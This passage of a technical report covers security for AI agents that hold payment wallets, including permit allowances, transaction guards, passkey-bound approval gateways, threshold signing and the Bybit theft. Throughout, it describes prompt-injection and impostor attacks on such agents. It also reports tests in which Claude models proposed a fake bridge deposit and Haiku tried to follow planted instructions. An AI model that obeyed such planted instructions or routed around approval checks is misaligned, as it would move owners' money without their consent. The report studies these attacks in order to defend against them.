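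A permit creates an allowance rather than making a payment, so the merchant can take 25 USDC from the wallet and send it to any address. The Friday deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit to the token contract. After that, the allowance lasts until somebody spends or cancels it, so a thief who steals the merchant's key a month later can still take the 25 USDC. Simulating the permit before signing it doesn't reveal this risk either, because the permit itself moves no money.

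You and colleagues define the *authority closure* of a signed object σ, written Auth(σ), as every sequence of transfers out of the wallet that someone holding it could cause. The holder may wait, try again, split the amount or choose a different recipient wherever the contracts allow it. An object respects a mandate *M* only if the mandate allows all of those sequences:

Auth(σ) ⊆ Allowed(*M*)

To test this, their program, Closure, works out the possible recipients *R*, the largest total amount *A* and the period from *f* to *l* in which transfers could happen. It compares them with the mandate's payees *Y*, cap *κ* and dates *t*₀ to *t*₁:

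*R* ⊆ *Y*, *A* ≤ *κ*, and [*f*, *l*] ⊆ [*t*₀, *t*₁]

The blockchain and token must also match. In the coffee example, the amount passes, but *R* includes every address and *l* is infinite, so Closure refuses to sign. No values in the permit's fields could change that. The researchers prove that a signed object must fix the recipient, limit the total and expire in time if it is to respect a mandate that does the same.

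Closure was tested on 2,130 generated objects by running almost 63,000 attack programs against copies of the relevant contracts. The attacks broke the mandate with 1,680 objects and failed with the other 450. Closure rejected all 1,680 harmful objects and accepted the other 450. Simulation alone accepted 840 of the harmful objects, and 265 passed both a check of the displayed fields and expiry date and a check of addresses against an approved list.

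Only 90 of the 265 objects were permits or similar allowances with the coffee problem. Another 90 became valid too early, 55 missed a limit by a tiny amount, and 30 were pairs that authorised the same payment twice. The researchers also wrote both the checker and the attacks, so the same oversight in both could have produced the perfect score. To guard against this, they ran a separate tool that generates its own sequences of actions. It broke the mandate with 49 of 56 harmful objects and with none that Closure had accepted.

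The usual x402 payment is safer than a permit. *Signed but Unbound* (You et al.) found that it fixes both the payee and the period in which the money can move. The small firm could therefore tell its wallet to sign ordinary x402 payments and refuse permits. Wang points out that freezing the agent will not cancel an allowance it has already granted. The owner has to revoke the allowance on the blockchain.

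### Checking the payment as it happens

Even a correct check can go out of date before the blockchain executes a transaction. For example, an agent might pay a supplier in a token whose creator can change the transfer fee. If the creator raises the fee from zero to 60% after the wallet checks the payment but before it executes, the wallet still sends the amount it approved, but the supplier receives only 40% of it and the creator gets the rest.

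In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) makes the transaction conditional on its result. A guard outside the agent simulates the transaction and checks its effects against the owner's policy. It then works out conditions for the real transaction, such as the minimum a supplier must receive, and uses a logic solver to prove that any result meeting them also meets the policy. The wallet's smart contract checks these conditions in the same step as the payment and cancels the whole transaction if any of them fails.

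The policy allows for some ordinary losses, such as exchange fees. In the tests, the unexplained loss *L* on a transaction that sent out value *V*, not counting payments to approved payees, had to satisfy:

*L* ≤ 0.03*V* + $25

The losses in one session also had to stay within 5,000 dollars.

Ghosh tested the system on 260 scripted scenarios, 140 of them harmful. It prevented harm in 131 of the harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of the 120 legitimate ones. A fixed list of approved addresses and operations prevented 71.4% of the harmful scenarios, and simulation without the final conditions prevented 57.9%. In 50 scenarios, conditions changed between the check and the payment. The attacker gained nothing in any of these against the full system, while simulation alone failed in all 50.

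In all nine failures, the attacker used a series of exchanges that each lost about 1.8%, a loss the policy allowed. The session limit kept the attacker's gain between $4,530 and $4,760. Ghosh designed both the system and the scenarios, so the overall rate is weak evidence about attacks in general, but the failures show how an attacker who knows the rules can act without breaking them.

In another 20 episodes, two live models, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, each carried out the same ten wallet tasks, six of which contained a planted instruction. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange, but both proposed a deposit into a fake *bridge* (a service that moves assets between blockchains). The guard rejected both deposits. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, but a safety filter in the software that ran the agent blocked those attempts before a proposal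 reached the guard.

The live test is therefore encouraging about the models but provides little evidence about the guard, which faced only two planted proposals. The guard refused the fake bridge because value left the wallet with nothing coming back, not because it recognised the bridge as fake, and Ghosh acknowledges that it would refuse a genuine bridge for the same reason.

The guard doesn't cover messages that the agent signs for somebody else to submit, such as permits and the usual x402 payment. A firm that pays through x402 would need a check like Closure before the wallet signs, while an agent that trades on exchanges would benefit more from Ghosh's conditions.

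### What the limits leave open

An impostor can still take up to the loss bound calculated earlier, and tight limits can also block legitimate transactions. When Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, the session limit blocked nine of the 200 because ordinary fees had used up the allowance for losses.

Limits also do little about theft through an approved payee. An impostor could have the agent order laptops from the firm's regular supplier and collect them, or could be working with someone at the supplier. The payee, amount and time would all be normal. Ghosh's system does not count a payment to an approved payee as a loss, so only the cap for that payee would limit the theft. You and colleagues cite work by Louck and colleagues in which an agent manipulated the contents of a basket within limits the user had approved. AP2's checkout mandate can help, but only if the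 owner has been specific about what the agent may buy.

When limits are enforced outside the agent, the most valuable target is the power to change them. Circle sends a one-time code by email to confirm each new rule. If the agent can read that inbox, an impostor could persuade it to request a higher limit, find the code and confirm the change. A provider that runs both the policy engine and the signing service is also a target because, like the aiAuthZ gateway, it is a single point of trust. Wang's protocol accepts changes only if a key on the owner's device has signed them, so the agent cannot approve them. But a thief who controls that device can raise the limits and then ask the agent to pay.

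## Approval by a person on a separate device

Under the small firm's limits, the agent needs a person's approval to pay a new supplier or spend more than 200 dollars. Requiring extra confirmation only for risky actions is called *step-up approval*. It is a suitable defence against impersonation because the request goes to the real owner, who knows whether they ordered the payment. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey that found some form of approval in 15 of 21 agent systems in production use. Whether approval would stop an impostor depends on where it comes from and what it covers.

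### Independence and the number of factors

*Multi-factor authentication* requires two or more kinds of evidence, called factors, such as a password and a phone, so that a thief who gets one still lacks the other. This works only if the factors are independent. Someone who types a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page gives the thief both at once. Article 9 of the European Commission's regulation on payment authentication therefore requires that a breach of one factor not compromise the others. Where a phone or other multi-purpose device handles a factor, the payment provider must also take precautions, such as running the security software in a separate protected environment.

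Whether an approval factor is independent depends on what the agent can access. A code sent to an inbox that the agent reads is not an independent factor, and neither is a key stored on the agent's machine. In one *Agents of Chaos* case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and the stranger who had requested the reset answered both times.

Kodathala and colleagues turn this into a test with two conditions. An approval protects a payment only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval specifies exactly the payment that then happens. The second condition, *effect binding*, prevents an owner's approval of one payment from releasing another.

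### The European rule on amount and payee

European law applies a version of effect binding to people's online payments. Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, on *dynamic linking*, requires the payment provider to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to issue an authentication code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The provider must also protect the displayed details from tampering, and under Article 4 it may accept each code only once. If the owner approves 180 dollars for a stationery supplier, nobody can use the resulting code to pay 1,800 dollars or to pay someone else.

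For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the listed payees. Read literally, this rule doesn't fix how the total is divided among them. A firm that approves 2,400 dollars for twelve suppliers at once would have to check that its provider also fixes each supplier's amount.

The rule doesn't cover anything else about a purchase. The amount and payee can both be right while the delivery address is wrong.

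### How a passkey signs a payment

A *passkey* is a private key that the owner's phone or other device keeps for one website or service. The service stores the matching public key when the owner registers. Later it sends the phone a *challenge*, a value for the phone to sign. The owner unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint, and the phone signs a message that covers the challenge and the website's address. The service checks the signature with the public key. A signature made on a fake website is useless at the real one because the addresses differ, and old signatures don't help anyone make a new one. The standard behind passkeys reached its third version in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*.

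In an ordinary login the challenge is a random number, so the signature shows only that the owner took part. If the service calculates the challenge from the details of a payment, the signature also covers those details.

The passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so the owner has to trust that the approval page describes the same payment. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, an extension for payments, reduces this problem by having the device sign the merchant's web address, the amount and the currency, which the bank then checks. MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation* explains that the browser draws the window with these details, so the merchant's page does not control it. This protection helps little if the agent controls the browser.

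A device can also prove its properties to the service, according to W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026). A payment service could use this to accept only passkeys held in hardware it recognises.

### From the agent's request to the owner's signature

Kodathala and colleagues combine these ideas in a gateway called Agent Step-Up. Earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, already tied approvals to exact actions, and the researchers built theirs mainly to measure what each part contributes. Suppose the small firm's agent wants to pay 1,800 dollars to a supplier it has never paid before:

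1. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which runs on a separate machine and holds the payment credentials. The agent may add an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the request into a fixed description, which includes the type of action, every recipient, the amount, all other details and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation and rejects any detail it doesn't recognise.
3. A policy engine in the gateway allows the payment, refuses it or requires approval. Here it requires approval, and the agent receives only a reference number.
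4. The owner opens a page that the gateway sends directly to their phone. The page shows a card drawn from the fixed description. The agent's explanation is in a closed box, labelled as untrusted.
5. If the owner agrees, the passkey on the phone signs a challenge calculated from the description.
6. The agent sends back the reference number. The gateway checks that the owner has signed, marks the approval as used and carries out the description it stored in step 2. If the agent sends different details at this point, the gateway refuses.

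If Δ is the description and *H* a function that gives any text a short, practically unique fingerprint, the gateway calculates:

*h* = *H*(Δ)

*c* = *H*(*h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

The phone signs the challenge *c*, which also covers the approval's reference number (*id*), a random number used only once (*n*) and the fingerprint of any standing permission the owner grants at the same time (*g*). A fixed label, omitted here, marks the message as an approval. Changing one digit of the supplier's account number changes *h* and therefore *c*, so the owner's signature no longer matches.

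Anyone with the public key can later confirm that the owner's phone signed that description. This was not possible with aiAuthZ, Kodathala's earlier gateway, because it shared a secret key with each user and could have produced the same codes itself.

The researchers also analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols against every move an attacker could make. Here, the attacker controls the agent. They proved that each approval works at most once, and that the gateway carries out a challenged payment only if the owner approved that payment. The second proof depends on three assumptions: the owner decides based on the card, not the agent's explanation; nobody else can register the owner's first passkey; and the page shows the same payment that it asks the phone to sign. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, guarantees that depended on it failed.

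### What common forms of approval lack

To compare designs, Kodathala and colleagues built several weaker forms of approval into the same gateway. Each lacks at least one property of the full design:

| Form of approval | Missing property |
|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's own chat | Independence from the agent |
| A phone prompt worded by the agent | A trustworthy display |
| A phone approval for a whole session | Effect binding and single use |
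| A one-time code | Effect binding and a record that others can verify |
| A signature with only payee and amount on display | A complete display |
| A trusted prompt on the agent's own machine | Independence if that machine is compromised, and a record that others can verify |

Existing software often has the same gaps. The researchers audited ten frameworks for running agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms they could test for this, the action carried out could differ from the one approved. None of the seven they could test for a limit on approval requests per run had one, and none of the frameworks produced a record that an outsider could verify. These findings apply to default settings, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

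The signed mandates in Google's AP2 resisted every test of binding. Its sample approval card was weaker because it shows a name that the merchant chose, while the mandate identifies the payee by an ID. Two different payees can therefore look the same to the owner.

The Stripe wallet that Hill describes covers much of both conditions, because the owner approves each request on the web or in a phone app and the wallet can restrict the resulting card or token. However, the agent supplies the context for each request, so the owner should judge the request by the restrictions on the card or token. An owner who approves on the web also needs a browser that the agent can't operate.

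### False descriptions and the trusted card

Kodathala and colleagues tested the card with 609 pairs of an ordinary task and a hostile one from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. The agent claimed to be doing the ordinary task while it requested the hostile action. The approver was a program that compared the information it was given with the task. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) when the program was given the agent's description, and in 3% (0% to 11%) when it was given the gateway's card. All of the remaining successes were actions that the policy allowed without requiring approval.

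That program compares details better than any person could, so the 3% is a best case. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. Against this approver, 54% of attacks succeeded with or without the card. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the figure to 5%. It is unknown which approver a busy owner would resemble more, which is a good reason to leave the explanation out.

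Showing only some of the details can also let more attacks through. When the agent described its actions honestly, a third simulated approver, which sometimes missed differences, let through 20% of attacks if it saw only the payee and amount, compared with 6% if it saw the full card. Many of these tasks involved emails, so the difference might be smaller for plain payments.

Some companies now use a language model in place of the human approver. The researchers gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's description of the request and 98% when they read the trusted card. Every model did better with the card, and the weakest caught 90%. In one example, the agent's description left out one of two recipients. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description and refused it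 when they read the card.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they read the card, but none when they read the agent's account. Most of these refusals were due to the test materials, which replaced each message with a phrase such as "report placeholder". The models gave the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the rate would be about 2%. The placeholder explains little of the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would have caught 92% of them even if every refusal that mentioned it counted as a miss.

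In all these tests, the approver had a correct statement of the task to compare with the card. An automated approver that takes the task from the agent's chat loses that advantage when an impostor poses as the owner. The impostor wrote the task, so the card matches it and the approver has no mismatch to detect. The researchers did not test this case. A human owner is better able to notice the fraud, because the card shows a payment they never ordered.

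The owner has less of an advantage when the order is genuine but the account number is false, as in the memory attacks on ElizaOS. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. The models also did worst when a changed value looked plausible, although they still caught 88% of those cases. This card marks first-time recipients, which gives the owner a reason to phone the supplier.

### Why the device has to be separate

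The second device itself made no measurable difference in these experiments. A trusted prompt on the agent's own machine did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons and in all the AgentDojo tests. The three exceptions came from a difference in standing permissions.

This result follows from the set-up, because the simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the screen of the machine running it. If an attacker does control that machine, the owner can't trust anything it displays. The case for a separate device therefore rests on theory, and the main theorem predates today's agents.

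Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer (2015), in *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication*, asked when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. Their model has four parties: the person *H*, the server *S*, the compromised computer *P* and a trusted device *D*. The person can read, compare and copy messages and make up random ones, but can't do cryptography unaided. The attacker controls *P* and can read or change anything sent to or from it. Any links between *D* and *H* or between *D* and *S* are secure, and *H* has no direct link to *S*.

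Suppose that the person starts with no secret shared with the server. Then a protocol can give *H* a secure channel to *S*, one that the attacker can neither read nor alter, if and only if:

(*D* → *H* and *H* ⇝ *S*) or (*H* → *D* and *D* ⇝ *S*)

A straight arrow is a direct link, and a wavy arrow is any route, including one through the compromised computer. The arrows mean that either the person can read something from the trusted device and has a route to the server, or the person can enter something into the device and the device has a route to the server. If the person and the device have no direct link, no protocol works, however good its cryptography.

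The device can be as simple as a sheet of paper. Some electronic voting schemes use one that lists a secret code for each candidate. The voter types one code into the computer, which can't tell which candidate it stands for or replace it with a valid code for another. But such a sheet allows only the choices printed on it, and an owner needs to approve payments that nobody could list in advance.

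To send an arbitrary message in secret, the person has to enter it into the trusted device. Approving a payment is easier because the agent already has the amount and payee. The server needs proof only that the message came from the owner and that nobody changed it. Basin and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the person has a route to the server and a direct link, in at least one direction, with the device, and the device has at least one link in and one link out.

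They illustrate this with a device that has a small screen but no keypad and no connection of its own to the server. Applied to a payment, it works as follows. The owner types the payment *m* into the computer, which passes it to the device. The device holds a key *k* that it shares with the bank, and displays *m* with a code:

*code* = *H*(*k*, *m*)

(Here *H* is the fingerprint function, not the person.) The owner checks the payment on the device's screen and types the code into the computer, which sends the payment and the code to the bank. If the computer changes the account number before passing the payment to the device, the owner can see the change on the screen. If it changes the number afterwards, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank refuses it. The scheme meets both conditions of the test for approvals because the computer never has the key and the code covers one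 exact payment.

The theorem has an exception for a person who already shares secrets with the server. But each secret works only once, so in practice the person would read them from a sheet, which also counts as a trusted device. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to AI agents and proves that a trusted device, or an equivalent outside the agent's control, is necessary but not sufficient.

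A phone counts as the trusted device only if the agent can't operate it. If the owner lets the agent control the phone's apps, *D* becomes part of *P*. The theorem also assumes that the person follows the protocol, which includes reading the screen.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to accept frequent requests without reading them. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built limits the requests. By default, it allows one waiting request per session and three per owner, and it locks out a requester after three refusals. In simulations without these limits, repeated requests always eventually got a harmful action approved. With the limits, this still happened 45% to 60% of the time.

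A simple calculation shows why limits help only so far. If the owner wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *k* requests is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If the owner has a 20% chance of wrongly approving each request, an attacker has a 49% chance of getting at least one approved with three requests and an 89% chance with ten. If the chance of error is 5%, three requests give the attacker a 14% chance. A lockout reduces the number of requests, *k*, and a clearer card reduces the chance of error, *p*, but the risk never reaches zero. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since an owner may be more alert after refusing a strange request and less alert when tired.

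The firm could also ask for approval less often. In another simulation, each request made the owner more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when nothing needed approval and in 35% when everything did. When only the amount or a new payee could trigger a request, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of those successes came from actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking changed with the assumptions about the owner's fatigue, so the exact figures shouldn't guide policy.

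Ordinary AgentDojo tasks needed 0.75 approvals each on average. At that rate, an agent handling 40 tasks a day would interrupt its owner 30 times. The small firm would do better to require approval only for new suppliers, payments above 200 dollars and changes to the limits.

Standing permissions also reduce interruptions. An owner can tick "allow similar" on a card to grant a permission that fixes the recipient, limits the amount and the number of uses, and expires. In one scenario, this lowered the attack success rate from 20% to zero for a simulated approver who usually noticed differences. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% for one who approved 30% of requests without reading them, because a single careless approval also covered later actions.

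No people took part in any of these tests. Kodathala and colleagues chose the simulated approvers' error rates, and they acknowledge that the results do not show how often a real person would notice an attack. The evidence is much stronger on what information an approver needs than on whether a tired owner will use it.

### Payments that never reach the owner

Approval does not stop a payment that the rules allow without it, such as 190 dollars to a listed supplier. The gateway's default policy requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, but the firm still needs its daily and weekly caps, because a limit over so short a period permits large losses in a day. The gateway should not skip approval just because the agent reports that its owner asked for the payment, since an agent in a state of identity compromise will report the same thing.

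The gateway also holds the payment credentials, so an attacker who controls it can pay without the owner's signature. The bank could prevent this by checking the signature itself, but the attacker could then try to get a real signature by showing the owner one payment and having the phone sign another. Software that the gateway doesn't control would therefore have to display the payment.

Banks and wallet companies would need a common format for such signatures. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, has working groups on delegating actions and payments to agents, and Google has contributed AP2 to them. The Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agent payments need human authorisation that others can verify cryptographically. Giving a gateway only part of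 the power to sign would also keep it from paying alone if it were compromised.

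## Dividing and delaying the power to sign

An account can require several parties to take part in each payment, so that breaking into one of them isn't enough to steal the money. It can also delay a payment to give somebody time to cancel it. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the collapse of the exchange Mt. Gox in 2014 showed the danger of keeping everyone's money behind one point of failure and encouraged the development of accounts with several signers.

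A *multi-signature account* is usually a smart contract that holds the money and a list of public keys. It pays only when it receives valid signatures from a minimum number of those keys, such as two of three. Each holder has their own complete key, and the blockchain shows which keys approved a payment. Newer versions can also apply time locks, spending limits and separate roles.

*Secret sharing* splits a key into pieces, called shares, and a minimum number of shares can rebuild it. Signing a payment means briefly rebuilding the whole key on one machine, where a thief who controls that machine can copy it. This makes secret sharing better for backups than for daily payments.

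With a *threshold signature*, at least *t* of *n* holders use their shares of the key to produce a signature together, and nobody ever assembles the whole key. On the blockchain, the result looks like an ordinary signature from an ordinary account. Wallet companies usually sell this as MPC (multi-party computation).

### Splitting a key into shares

Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, in this case 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

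*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

The holders receive the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 (13 modulo 11) and 5 (16 modulo 11). The secret is the value at *x* = 0, which the owner gives to nobody.

The holders at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 can recover it by finding the slope. Between their two points the line goes from 10 to 5, so twice the slope is −5, which equals 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7. They can also multiply each share by a weight that depends only on who is taking part. For these two holders the weights are 7 and 5:

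7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 7 (mod 11)

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of the share 10 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10. A secret of 0 would need a slope of 10, a secret of 1 a slope of 9, and each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope. The owner chose the slope at random, so all 11 secrets remain as likely as before. Real keys are numbers of about 77 digits. A scheme that needs three holders uses a curve with an *x*² term instead of a line.

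### Signing without assembling the key

FROST is a threshold signature protocol, published as the internet document RFC 9591 in 2024, that needs two rounds of messages. Suppose the holders at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3 want to sign a payment:

1. Before any payment, each holder gets a share, either from a trusted dealer or through a procedure in which the holders create the key jointly. The account has one public key.
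2. In the first round, each participating holder generates two random numbers for this signature only. It sends a coordinator a *commitment* to each, which fixes the number without revealing it.
3. The coordinator sends both holders the payment and the full list of commitments. A holder can inspect the payment at this point and refuse.
4. In the second round, each holder merges its two random numbers into one value, *k*ᵢ. It also calculates a challenge, *c*, which is a fingerprint of the payment, the public key and the combined commitments. From its share *s*ᵢ and its weight *λ*ᵢ it produces a partial signature.
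5. The coordinator adds up the partial signatures. The total and the combined commitment form an ordinary signature that anyone can check with the public key.

The partial signature in step 4 is:

*z*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ + *c* × *λ*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

In the small example, let *c* = 2, *k*₁ = 4 and *k*₃ = 9. One holder computes 4 + 2 × 7 × 10 = 144, which is 1 modulo 11. The other computes 9 + 2 × 5 × 5 = 59, which is 4 modulo 11. Their total is 5. Somebody with the whole key would have computed 4 + 9 + 2 × 7 = 27, which is also 5 modulo 11.

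The random numbers hide the shares, so a holder that reused them could reveal its share. Each holder needs two of them because an attacker could otherwise run many signing sessions at once and combine the answers into a signature that nobody approved. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which Bitcoin accepts. Ordinary accounts on Ethereum and Base use ECDSA signatures instead, and threshold protocols for ECDSA are more complicated.

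This mathematics does not test whether the payment is a good idea. A holder can stop a deceived agent only by inspecting the payment in step 3, and FROST leaves that inspection to whoever builds the system.

### What the other signer checks

Suppose the small firm's payments agent has one share and an outside service, the co-signer, has the other. A thief who copies the agent's share can't sign alone. But if the co-signer signs whatever the agent sends, an impostor still only has to deceive the agent. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) describes the same weakness at exchanges, where a group of signers will endorse a malicious request if they all trust one compromised approval service.

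Dividing the key therefore protects against its theft, but protects against a deceived agent only if another key holder checks the request independently. Like any policy engine, this co-signer needs rules and running totals that the agent can't alter, and it has to read the payment itself.

| Attack | Co-signer that signs whatever the agent sends | Co-signer that checks payee, mandate and running total |
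|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's share | Stops it, unless the thief can also send requests as the agent | Limits the thief to payments within the rules |
| An impostor orders a payment to a new address | Signs | Refuses |
| A false note replaces a supplier's account number | Signs | Refuses |
| An impostor splits a large sum among listed payees | Signs every payment | Stops at the cap |
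| An impostor orders goods from a listed supplier, within the mandate | Signs | Signs |

A checking co-signer is no use if the other holders can sign without it. If *h* of the *n* holders check requests independently and a signature needs *t* holders, every group that can sign includes a checker only if:

*n* − *h* < *t*

A two-of-three arrangement with one checker fails this test, because the other two holders can sign together. If the firm kept a backup share on the agent's server, an attacker who controlled that server could sign without the co-signer. The firm could instead give the third share to the owner, who reads each payment on a separate device before signing. Two of the three holders would then be checkers, and any pair would include at least one.

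Two checkers protect no better than one against a fault that defeats both. Syed and colleagues warn that sharing administrator passwords, approval interfaces or recovery secrets can create such a fault in services that look separate. For example, if a company's two co-signers download the supplier list from the same server, an attacker who alters that list could deceive both.

The number of shares needed to sign is also separate from the number of people whose approval an organisation requires. As *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) points out, two officers may have to approve a transfer even though only machines hold the shares, and those machines may have no right to approve anything. A payment should have both the required shares and the required approvals. If a hacked server falsely reports that the officers agreed, the machines can produce a valid signature without any officer's consent.

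*Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes a design in which each approver checks its own policy, then uses its own key to sign a statement covering the account, the policy, the type of operation and a fingerprint of the payment. The system accepts the payment only if it receives enough of these signatures and enough correct shares. This leaves a record of who approved what, but an approver whose policy is to trust the agent would still approve an impostor's payment.

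Syed and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for exchanges. The customer's confirmation goes straight to the signers, bypassing the server that builds the transaction. Each signer decodes the transaction for itself, compares it with the confirmation, and waits to sign until a separate ledger has reserved the money under a budget.

Their test program included the checks but not threshold signing or a real blockchain. It rejected all 1,200 requests built to break a rule and accepted all 3,000 valid ones, which shows that the program follows its rules but not how many real attacks it would stop. Two other tests are more informative. When 64 requests for 20 units each competed for a budget of 100, the program admitted five in each of 20 trials, so simultaneous requests didn't spend the same money twice. The researchers then gave the attacker the key that certifies customers' confirmations.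 The false payments passed the comparison, but the budget still stopped them after 90 units plus 10 reserved for fees.

### Circle's two shares

Circle's agent wallets require two key shares to sign a payment and keep both away from the agent. Circle says it can't move money without the user's involvement, so a thief who broke into Circle alone could not empty the wallet.

An impostor can get a payment signed without holding either share. The agent operates the wallet through a command-line tool, and Circle provides a login method for agents that can't respond to an email prompt. Once logged in, the agent can spend within the owner's limits without further approval, so a payment it makes for an impostor is validly signed with both shares.

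Circle itself screens every transfer against sanctions lists and applies the owner's spending limits and address lists. Sanctions screening will rarely stop an impostor, who can create a new address that isn't on any list. Most of the protection against deception therefore comes from the owner's rules. A single-key wallet would stop the same false orders if the same rules were enforced outside the agent.

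### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about 1.5 billion dollars from an account belonging to Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, although at least three people had to approve each transfer. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. Estimates of the loss range from 1.4 to 1.5 billion dollars. *RiskTagger* (2025), a paper about tracing laundered cryptocurrency, gives a total of 1.5 billion but lists 401,000 ether and three related tokens with a combined value of just under 1.4 billion, so the estimates may differ because they use different prices.

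The money was in a multi-signature contract made by the company Safe, and Bybit's signers used Safe's website to view and approve transfers. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* traces the attack to a Safe developer's computer, where a contaminated software project was active on 4 February. The thieves got past multi-factor authentication with login tokens that were still valid for Safe's cloud account. *RiskTagger* reports that they altered the website's code on 19 February.

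Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what the altered code did:

1. It checked whether the wallet and the signer belonged to Bybit. For everybody else, the site worked normally.
2. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, it saved a copy of the details.
3. It replaced the transfer with a different transaction and sent that to the signer's own wallet for signing.
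4. After the signer approved, it put the original details back beside the new signature.

Rivas and colleagues infer that the remaining signers also saw the routine transfer they expected. They all used the same website, and each signed the substitute transaction.

The signers' wallets received the true transaction, but in a form that few people can read. One of the few visible differences was an operation code of 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0. This was not a reliable warning, because Bybit had used code 1 for a legitimate transfer in January. The signers approved data they could not interpret, which is called *blind signing*.

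Code 1 stands for a delegated call, which runs another program with the wallet's own storage and authority. The thieves' program had a function named "transfer", like a normal token payment, but the function overwrote the place where the wallet stores the address of its own code. From then on the wallet ran the thieves' code, and they could take everything without another signature. The signers had handed over control of the whole wallet, so CryptoSlate understates the attack when it describes it as a change of destination address.

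*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's website two minutes after the theft, but investigators found a copy in Chrome's stored files. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* estimates that the thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. The FBI expected them to launder the rest, some of which they had already spread over thousands of addresses.

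Several people approved the transaction with valid signatures. But they all relied on the same website to see what they were signing, so one false page deceived them all. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several safeguards at once. A fourth or fifth signer using the same page would probably have signed too.

Accounts differ on how much Bybit is to blame. The security firm Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit, according to DL News, and Bybit has stressed that the fault lay with an outside service. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) also points to Bybit's procedures, which had too little independent verification before approval and no live monitoring of signing. These explanations are compatible, because the break-in at Safe produced the false page and Bybit had given its signers no reliable second source to compare it with.

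### What changed in signing practice

Safe rebuilt its infrastructure and replaced all its credentials. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its server also now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match the transaction's details. That check would have exposed the mismatch created in step 4, but it would not stop a more careful attacker who submitted the malicious transaction openly to the server and changed only what the website displayed.

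Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025) reports nine security audits within a month and more than 50 new measures. The exchange adopted multi-party computation and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys). Both protect keys, but the thieves never took the keys. Bybit also had security experts supervise each authorisation from start to finish, which comes closer to addressing the original fault if the supervisors don't rely on the same screen as the signers.

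Rivas and colleagues recommend signing devices that display the transaction's details, although these can't yet decode one operation nested inside another. They also suggest a simpler wallet contract without delegated calls, and an internal service that compares every transaction with fixed policies. A co-signer with the single rule "no delegated calls" would have blocked the theft, but also the legitimate transfer in January, so Syed and colleagues want such operations to go through a separate approval process.

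Despite these lessons, a much larger theft from Binance followed 20 months later, in October 2026. The thieves again obtained valid signatures, and again there was no evidence that they had copied a key.

### Vaults and waiting periods

A *vault account* makes each withdrawal wait before the money leaves. The small firm could keep 40,000 dollars in a vault and 10,000, or about four days' spending, in the agent's wallet. A refill would work like this:

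1. The agent requests a transfer from the vault to its wallet. The contract records the amount, the destination and the time.
2. Monitoring software that the agent can't control sends an alert to the owner's phone.
3. For the next 72 hours, anyone with a second key can cancel the transfer. The owner keeps this key away from the agent.
4. If nobody cancels, the contract releases the money.

The second key should be able to cancel a withdrawal but not choose where money goes. A thief who stole it could then block the firm's payments but not take the money. Syed and colleagues similarly warn that an emergency pause function must not become an unrestricted way to move funds.

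A delay helps only if detection and response together take less time than the wait:

*D* + *R* < *T*

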